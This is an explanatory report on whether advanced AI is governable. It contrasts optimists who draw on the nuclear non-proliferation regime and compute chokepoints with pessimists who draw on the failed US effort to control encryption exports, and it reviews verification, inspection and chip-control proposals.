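# Optimistic and pessimistic verdicts on the governability of advanced AI

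## The two verdicts and what "governable" means

A technology is governable to the extent that states and other bodies can set limits on it and have them followed. Researchers and officials disagree about how governable advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, and both camps argue from the history of earlier technologies. Optimists liken AI to nuclear technology, which a few actors build from scarce equipment that inspectors can track. Pessimists liken it to software, especially encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Software is easy to copy, companies earn money by spreading it, and outsiders can rarely tell who is running which software.

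The nuclear comparison is especially common in proposals about catastrophic risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use it to learn both what might work and what will not. The comparison is still disputed. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argued that efforts to verify limits on AI can benefit from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blamed nuclear analogies for misdirecting AI policy.

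### The verdicts in short

The optimistic verdict starts from compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs a great deal of compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are detectable, because they fill industrial buildings and use as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can stop others from using them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how fast each one runs. Finally, very few companies make them. In 2024, TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it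 depended on machines that only ASML built. Each of these companies is a chokepoint, an input or production stage so concentrated that controlling it limits everyone downstream.

If this verdict is right, the organisations able to build a frontier model should remain few and easy to identify, and states that agree on a limit should be able to verify each other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would for example forbid large-scale training but let chips keep running existing AI services. Among other measures, it proposes capping the speed of the links between chips so that inspectors could tell permitted work from prohibited training.

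Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, state the pessimistic verdict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. The core techniques are well known, and a rival state can match the most advanced systems within months, so any attempt at containment would constantly erode. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes a similar argument from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade.

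According to this verdict, many people will soon have cheap access to capabilities that only frontier models have today, and governments trying to prevent this will adopt steadily more intrusive measures. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to move from controlling chip exports to requiring licences for releasing models, and then to restricting what researchers may publish.

The two verdicts appear to contradict each other on a matter of fact, since chips are a physical bottleneck, but they mostly address different tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips a modest measure and say they do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation. Sastry and colleagues focus mostly on monitoring and limiting the construction of the largest models. The way developers make a model explains how both can have a point.

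### How a model becomes a file

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Before training, these numbers are useless. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode patterns general enough for the model to write code or answer a chemistry question. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this main stage, called pre-training, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips weeks or months. Further training on narrower material or with feedback then makes the model more useful, usually with less compute.

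The developer ends up with a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used to train the model, perhaps a few dozen chips for a frontier model, according to a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, and running models already used more of the world's AI compute than training them did. But someone who wants a model for one purpose does not need that much hardware.

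Many companies keep the file containing a model's trained parameters on machines they control and let customers send requests to it, which allows the company to watch for misuse and cut people off. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. A hacker or an employee might also steal a file that a company keeps private. Developers can even reproduce some of a model's capability without the file, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which about 1,000 such answers were enough to tune a highly capable model. Distillation helps others catch up, but it cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

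Hatz lists the release of trained weights among the places where the comparison between compute and uranium fails. A developer that gives away its weights still has them all, unlike a state that gives away enriched uranium. Hatz also lists the fact that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for a detector to pick up.

Both verdicts start from this gap between the cost of training and the cost of copying. Sastry and colleagues take it as the reason to act early, because once copies can run on modest hardware in unknown places, rules about use will miss some of them, and regulators will need some control over development too. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from the same gap that acting early gains little time. How much time it gains is partly an empirical question, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several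 months behind the best private ones.

Since 2025, developers have drawn more of their gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. To that extent, copying a model's weights no longer gives someone its full capability, because a person with few chips gets slower or weaker results from them. This somewhat strengthens the optimists' case for as long as chips stay scarce.

### Four things a government might try to govern

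Arguments about "governing AI" often slide between different objects, and enforcement looks quite different for each.

| Object | What a rule might do | What helps or hinders enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict sales, or keep a register of who owns them | Few firms make them, and inspectors can count them |
| Training runs | Require notice or permission above a set amount of compute | Large runs need large sites, but seeing a site does not reveal what its chips are doing |
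| Trained models | Require secure storage, or restrict publication | Copies are nearly free, and nobody can recall them |
| Uses | Ban or license particular applications | Big services are visible; one private copy is not |

Optimists mostly talk about chips and training runs, while pessimists mostly talk about trained models and their uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that "non-proliferation" in AI usually refers to chips, and considers extending it to model weights, algorithms and data, which are harder to keep in one place.

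Sastry and colleagues come close to agreeing with the pessimists about trained models. They rated the inputs and the output of training on their four properties, and compute scored high on all of them. The trained model scored low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high only on concentration of supply, which is still in the hands of a few developers.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, probably offers the most useful way to sort the dispute. A policy can have a frontier target, such as knowing who is training the largest models, or a fixed-capability target, such as keeping terrorists away from any model able to help them engineer smallpox. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, which leaves fewer developers there, but the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly once somebody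 has reached it. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class cluster often fits on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium each year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up examining everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner holds something like both verdicts. She thinks export controls could realistically reduce the number of players able to build the largest clusters but are useless against a person with eight chips in a basement.

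Her distinction also shows how the word "frontier" can mislead. Some researchers, including Hatz, use "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could endanger public safety. This report uses it for the most capable models at a given time, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it, even though it remains as dangerous as before. Even if frontier AI in this sense is governable, last year's models may not be.

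### What success would look like

A regime is the set of treaties, rules, institutions and norms that together govern a technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into the rules, the institutions that enforce them and settle disputes, and the technical mechanisms that show whether anyone is cheating. These mechanisms are part of verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Nuclear verification includes devices as simple as seals, and inspectors have more than 23,000 of them in place on containers and equipment.

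Verification is harder for a dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or harmful uses, because an inspector has to find out what the equipment is doing as well as where it is. Nuclear technology and encryption are both dual-use, so this feature alone is not enough to predict which precedent AI will follow. Many of the writers in Hatz's review doubt that outsiders could ever check AI software well. One of them, Baker, argues that the difficulty might shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if agreements focus on chips and the technical work starts early enough.

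Technical feasibility is only part of governability. *How to Catch a GPU* deliberately leaves aside legal and commercial obstacles and the objections of sovereign states. Sastry and colleagues likewise say that society could monitor and restrict compute "should it choose to do so". A pessimist can accept every technical claim in both papers and still expect governments not to make that choice, or not to stick to it.

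People also mean different things when they call a regime a success:

- **Prevention:** nobody builds the technology, or the dangerous form of it.
- **Slower spread:** others get it later than they otherwise would.
- **Fewer holders:** the number of actors who have it stays small.
- **Safer use:** those who have it cause fewer accidents and less harm.
- **No catastrophic use:** the worst outcome does not happen, whoever has the technology.

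The record on nuclear weapons is good by some measures and poor by others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten states that have acquired them, out of dozens that could have, and no state has used one in war since 1945. The record so far is good on limiting the number of holders and avoiding catastrophic use, but prevention failed, and states with established arsenals are still modernising them. Fear of retaliation, rather than the regime, may also explain much of the restraint.

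Vermeer's own test for failure is narrower than any of these. He counts an event as a governance failure only when a breach of existing controls leads to an outcome that people broadly consider bad. This excludes harm that no control covered, which could be a lot of harm in the case of AI because its risk management is still largely voluntary.

People who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts if they measure success differently. Suppose that controls keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for eight months. They have failed if the goal was prevention, but if the goal was to slow the spread, they might be worth a lot, provided that hospitals and power companies use that time to repair their defences, and very little otherwise. The number of actors who hold the capability is an especially unreliable measure for AI, because any one of them can undo the restriction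 in an afternoon by publishing the model's weights.

### Which evidence answers which question

A single historical case, such as the control of nuclear weapons or the failed attempt to restrict encryption, can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about. It cannot show how often to expect that outcome or what would have happened without the regime. Researchers use checklists to compare several technologies on the same features and judge which of them AI resembles, but the result depends on how much weight they give each feature. With formal models and larger datasets, they can also examine whether a favourable condition still helps when another is absent, which checklists do not address.

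Studies of disasters and other shocks provide evidence about political will, including whether governments that have refused limits accept them after a catastrophe. Measurements of who owns the chips and how fast AI capabilities spread can be used to check whether the facts behind each analogy hold today. The policy record since 2023 shows what governments have agreed to and enforced when they had the chance. Researchers who study belief examine whether the verdicts help to bring about what they predict, since a government convinced that control is hopeless has little reason to attempt it.

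## The nuclear precedent and the case for optimism

At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of the four it had then, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he went as high as 25, according to *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). The world now has nine, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

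Optimists about AI often start from the gap between those numbers. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, made the case in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Jet engines, microwave ovens and nearly everything else engineers invented in the 1940s spread worldwide, but the bomb did not.

### How nuclear weapons stayed rare

Most experts of the time shared Kennedy's pessimism. Robichaud cites a later survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, which found that the overwhelming majority thought further spread was inevitable. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make the bomb had done so. The forecasters were right that the knowledge would spread and that even poor countries could build a bomb if they were determined enough. But they wrongly assumed that the barriers were technological, when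 most governments that could have built a bomb decided not to.

The secret study behind Kennedy's warning illustrates the mistake. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them, China, India, South Africa and Israel, eventually built a bomb. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not, although Sweden and Australia had been among the first to consider it seriously.

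The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. A more ambitious American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, had already failed. Sharing the technology also spread the means of misusing it, and by the early 1960s many countries were planning or building plants that could make bomb fuel.

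The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set different terms for states with and without nuclear weapons. Members that had already tested a weapon promised not to pass on weapons technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Other members promised not to acquire weapons, accepted IAEA inspections and kept access to peaceful nuclear technology. France and China stayed out at first. So did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence.

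Governments built much of the rest of the non-proliferation system after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspections. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for sensitive exports. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. States that cheated risked sanctions and sometimes military attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since India's test, and South Africa dismantled its six.

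Robichaud suspects that a norm mattered more than any of these measures, because most governments came to see little value in having nuclear weapons. Scholars still dispute whether the NPT caused that restraint or only reflected it. The regime did much less to limit the arsenals of states that already had weapons. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers had 57,000 warheads between them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 in January 2026, and that military stockpiles held about 130 more than a year earlier.

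### Why inspectors follow the uranium

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA concentrates on this material because getting it is the hardest step in making a weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

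There are two ways to get fissile material. The first is to enrich uranium, using centrifuges to concentrate one of its isotopes, slightly for reactor fuel and much further for a bomb. An operator can rearrange the same centrifuges to go from one to the other, so analysts watch a country's "breakout time", the least time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The second is to use a reprocessing plant to separate out the plutonium that reactors produce as a by-product.

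Under safeguards, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, send samples to laboratories and compare buildings with their floor plans. They leave seals and cameras behind, so that if nobody has opened a container since the last visit, the old measurement still holds. Declarations help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

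For decades this system had a major weakness, because inspectors mostly visited only sites that states had declared. Iraq nearly built a bomb in buildings next to the ones they were visiting, and outsiders discovered the programme only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared sites, and 140 states have accepted it. Baker found no known major failure of safeguards under the Additional Protocol. Even so, the IAEA has relied heavily on intelligence agencies, which were the main way it learned of secret facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

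### The argument from resemblance

Optimists carry this logic over to AI in four steps:

1. Chips take the place of fissile material, as the input that is much harder to obtain than the knowledge of how to use it.
2. Few companies make them, and the sites that hold large numbers of them are expensive and hard to hide.
3. An international body could therefore count the chips, follow them from factory to user and inspect the largest sites.
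4. Rival states have a reason to allow this, because they fear the same catastrophe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together to limit the spread of the bomb.

Some of the best-known advocates of this argument build the technology themselves. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. That month, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), on AI systems far more capable than people. They predicted a need for "something like an IAEA" with authority over any project above a set level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects.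 Companies could adopt parts of the scheme before any government required them.

They were optimistic about inspection but not about prevention. They wrote that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and the number of builders is growing fast. Pessimists make the same argument against control in general.

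### Comparing compute with uranium

Sastry and colleagues make the most detailed comparison between nuclear production and AI development. Mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, which gives outsiders a chance to monitor them.

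The analogy between chips and uranium is loose, as the paper admits. Uranium is the material being processed, whereas a chip does the processing. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. The material processed there is data, which anyone can copy.

The table compares uranium and compute on the four properties that Sastry and colleagues use, with some of the limits they concede.

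| Property | Uranium | Compute | Admitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Emits radiation, and enrichment scatters telltale particles | Large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | Some sites could be underground or inside factories, and developers may learn to split training across several small ones |
| Excludability | The holder can refuse to share a scarce material | The holder can cut a user off, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once | Smugglers move chips, and customers can rent them remotely |
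| Quantifiability | Inspectors measure weight and level of enrichment | Inspectors count chips and look up their speed | Better algorithms need less compute each year for the same result |
| Concentration of supply | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls | A single company at some stages | Controls encourage excluded states to build their own supply chain |

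Compute does better than uranium in the last row, which supports the optimists. The most serious limit is probably quantifiability, because a compute threshold goes out of date. Specialised models also fall below it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at that task with less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. For this reason, a 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data than for other models.

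The security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison outright in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually. Developers can also improve their models with better algorithms, which they can copy and share without limit, and companies profit from making trained models widely available.

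Sastry and colleagues accept most of these facts but, much like Toner, distinguish the frontier from a fixed level of capability. They argue that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, governments can regulate the few developers at the frontier through their chips. They concede that controls may only delay access to older capabilities.

In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, who are otherwise critical of the nuclear analogy, agree that restrictions on chips can limit who builds cutting-edge models. They call the need for finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. They do not expect any controls to contain a finished model or rule out its misuse. As an example of how cheap misuse can be, Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight Meta model, with $200 and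 one chip.

### Private companies and general-purpose products

States ran the dangerous parts of early nuclear development, while companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They conclude that governments lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge that a ban would have to cover.

Optimists can answer with Baker's point that IAEA safeguards already apply to many private nuclear energy companies. A state signs the agreement and requires the operators on its territory to keep accounts and admit inspectors. Private ownership is therefore no legal obstacle to inspection, though it may still be a practical one. An electricity company loses little when an inspector counts its fuel rods, whereas AI developers guard their methods from one another. They would also compete with the inspectorate for staff. Andersson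 Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Commercial value is a harder problem, and it arises because AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out, so strict controls on it are a small burden for most countries. Similar controls on AI would hinder hospitals, banks and software firms, which would all have a reason to look for ways around them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen the bodies that already govern each field, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

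Optimists reply by proposing narrower rules. OpenAI proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and chips not meant for AI. They estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run at the executive order's general threshold would cost at least $100 million, more than individuals, university laboratories and start-ups can afford. A rule with that threshold would hardly affect hospitals or banks.

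Horowitz and Kahn have a good answer to the proposal to regulate only the largest models. If open-weight models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, such a rule would be easy to enforce but would miss most of the uses that governments worry about. The nuclear comparison would hold only for dangers that appear first, or only, in the largest models.

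### Where peaceful work ends

According to Klyman and Piliero, a hard line between civilian and military programmes made nuclear control much easier. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States has made nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis, supplying fuel to partners that agree not to enrich it. AI has no equivalent line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

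Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, thinks this contrast makes the nuclear side look better than it is. Most nuclear crises, she writes, centered on disagreement about where the line was. States settled these disagreements through political, legal and technical bargaining, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most foolproof. The NPT supports her view. It allows members to run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a country can obey every rule and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

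Her history is a good reply to the claim that AI governance must wait for a clear line to appear, but it does less to show that inspectors could tell whether an AI system had crossed one. Nuclear negotiators argued about what level of enrichment to permit, but both sides could measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

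Robichaud adds that separating military from peaceful uses may not even be the main task in AI, because safety researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not do what their makers intended.

### Continuous value and shared fear

Horowitz and Kahn also object that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, while that of AI is continuous. Even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, and they cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much a first weapon matters. The value of AI, like that of aircraft carriers or electricity, depends on how good the technology is and how well a country uses it.

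A nuclear regime has one obvious threshold, and nearly every government can see when a state crosses it, whereas an AI regime would have to choose a threshold on a continuum and justify it. But because AI's value is continuous, partial control is still useful. A state whose model is a year behind its rival's is at a disadvantage, even though it still has AI. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls can provide a window of time, and that the question is what to do with it.

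They also concede that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though in mid-2025 they regarded the concept as ambiguous and unproven. The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for the technology that OpenAI's leaders wanted an agency to inspect, although the critics were not sure it would ever exist.

The fourth step of the argument, shared fear, is the weakest. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, and AI has had no comparable demonstration. Optimists can point to the hundreds of AI scientists and other experts who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Röhrlich adds that it is too simple to say the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several founders of the nuclear order doubted that anyone could stop the spread, and they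 needed more than a decade to create the first international authority. Robichaud concludes that weak early rules for AI are no reason to despair. But nuclear rules took three decades to become strong, and there may not be that much time to govern AI.

### Whether inspectors could do the job

Baker makes the most careful optimistic case, partly because the claim is narrow. It covers rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes the chips contain mechanisms to help inspectors, such as an activity log that would reveal tampering. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, calls the result "qualified optimism".

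The report examines whether each obstacle to such a scheme was manageable in the nuclear case. It counts an obstacle as manageable if states adopted a nuclear verification system that faced one at least as difficult, and the system worked. On secrecy, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, a later American-Russian treaty, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that concealed their design. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left the plant, without going inside. On cost, rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The lack of precedent was also a problem for the IAEA, which began with only research reactors and took on other facilities over the following decades.

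All of this depends on two preparations that Baker calls "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, so they could strengthen it quickly when the political will appeared.

A weakness of this method is that it matches each obstacle with whichever treaty handled it best, even though the treaties differed a lot. Two superpowers let each other's inspectors near their missiles, while nearly 190 states accept IAEA inspections, mostly of civilian plants. An agreement on frontier AI might need many members and access to sites they consider vital to their security, a combination that no nuclear system had to manage to that degree. Baker also acknowledges that no nuclear inspector has had to catch a violation with limited access to source code, chips or models.

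Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a wider record of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national ones did. The researchers infer that an AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing and send people to investigate anomalies. They want some inspections to start automatically, because states have tended not to accuse violators with powerful protectors. The counts show what negotiators chose, which is weaker evidence than a record of which mechanisms caught violations. The researchers also warn that AI capabilities change every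 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures.

Their colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) have more modest expectations. They think reporting requirements like those in arms control could be applied to frontier models, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to arrange and justify. They predict that oversight will stay selective.

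### Uses of the analogy that need no resemblance

Hatz, who is also at Uppsala, argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook much of what scholars do with the comparison. Her review covers 43 works. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She kept those that focused on AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, then added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI.

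Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they also favour people who found one. The 43 works show how researchers use the analogy but cannot show what share of experts accept it.

Hatz sorts this research into four problem areas. The first is the early development of transformative technologies, including whether secrecy helped. In one study, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers should not count on keeping a long lead. The second is international security, where researchers apply ideas about arms races and deterrence. One proposal is that rival states could deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The third, institutions and agreements, includes most of the debate about an "IAEA for AI", and much of this literature is critical. The fourth, domestic safety regulation, is the most recent and the most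 hopeful, and researchers there use nuclear power as a source of rules on liability, incident reporting and acceptable risk.

Across these areas, she finds three uses for nuclear history that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. It provides concepts for describing competition between states, including how AI competition differs, and warnings about what fails. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

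None of these uses makes an AI regime more likely to succeed, and some of the warnings apply directly to chip controls, the optimists' favourite tool. In a study included in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to a belief that it would cement American nuclear dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Many plans for controlling chips depend on a small group of advanced states restricting supply to everyone else.

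## The encryption precedent and the case for pessimism

The United States has also tried to restrict the supply of software. Until the 1970s, few people outside the armed forces, the diplomatic service and the intelligence agencies had any use for strong encryption, so the government had it almost to itself. Then banks, software companies and eventually ordinary internet users began to want it. Officials tried for about 25 years to slow its spread, then largely gave up in 2000. Pessimists expect controls on AI models to fail in the same way.

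### From state secret to published method

An encryption program relies on a secret number called a key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a key in private. A year later the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design, for its sensitive but unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had recommended changes to that design, and the key shrank from 128 bits to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.

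The NSA first tried to control research. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned that a conference talk on the new methods might break export law, and a professor's patent application was put under a secrecy order. The talk went ahead, and the order did not last. From 1980, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA for review before publication, and the agency asked for few changes.

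Vermeer treats this arrangement as an early success because the NSA discussed the problem openly and universities came to accept that the agency had a legitimate interest. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) calls the government's effort a dramatic failure because officials had wanted legal power over research and got a voluntary scheme.

### Controlling the products

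Officials had more success controlling products. Encryption was on the US Munitions List along with weapons, so a company needed State Department approval for each foreign customer, which could take months. The National Research Council committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would lose some access in the long run.

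No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules had a similar effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build and support two versions of each product, so it often sold the weaker version at home too.

The rules came to depend on key length. Under a 1992 deal that the NSA and the Commerce Department made with a leading software company, products with keys of up to 40 bits got quick approval. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month. Finding a 56-bit key took about 65,000 times as much work.

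In 1993 the government also began to promote key escrow, in which someone keeps a spare key that police and intelligence agencies can obtain. The first product, the Clipper chip, would have given telephones strong encryption while the government held a copy of each chip's key. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed it. The computer scientist Matt Blaze then found a flaw that could shut the government out of the system, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from an institute that favours strong encryption. Few people bought the chip. Officials later offered software companies easier exports in return for escrow, but most of the industry disliked that too, and the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997.

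### Programs as publications

Meanwhile, individuals were testing whether the export rules could apply to software that its author gave away. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to the field, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It was posted only on American sites, but people abroad soon had it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. In another case, the State Department told an engineer named Phil Karn that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

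Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher he had invented. The State Department replied that he did, even for the academic paper describing it, and he sued. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Officials therefore could not demand a licence before publication when they had unlimited discretion to refuse it and no court could review their decision.

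The ruling is less of a precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued new export rules before the rehearing and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

### The end of most controls

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy as a whole. Thirteen of the sixteen members of the council's committee had security clearances, and many opponents of the controls expected the committee to support the government. In 1996 it concluded instead that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that the debate did not depend on classified information.

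The Clinton administration retreated slowly. It moved most commercial encryption off the Munitions List in 1996 and freed many products with 56-bit keys in 1998, when customers already wanted 128-bit keys. In 1999 a bill to end most of the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. That September, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the government would change the rules itself. The regulations of January 2000 let companies export retail products of almost any strength after a single review, though sales to foreign governments stayed under tighter control.

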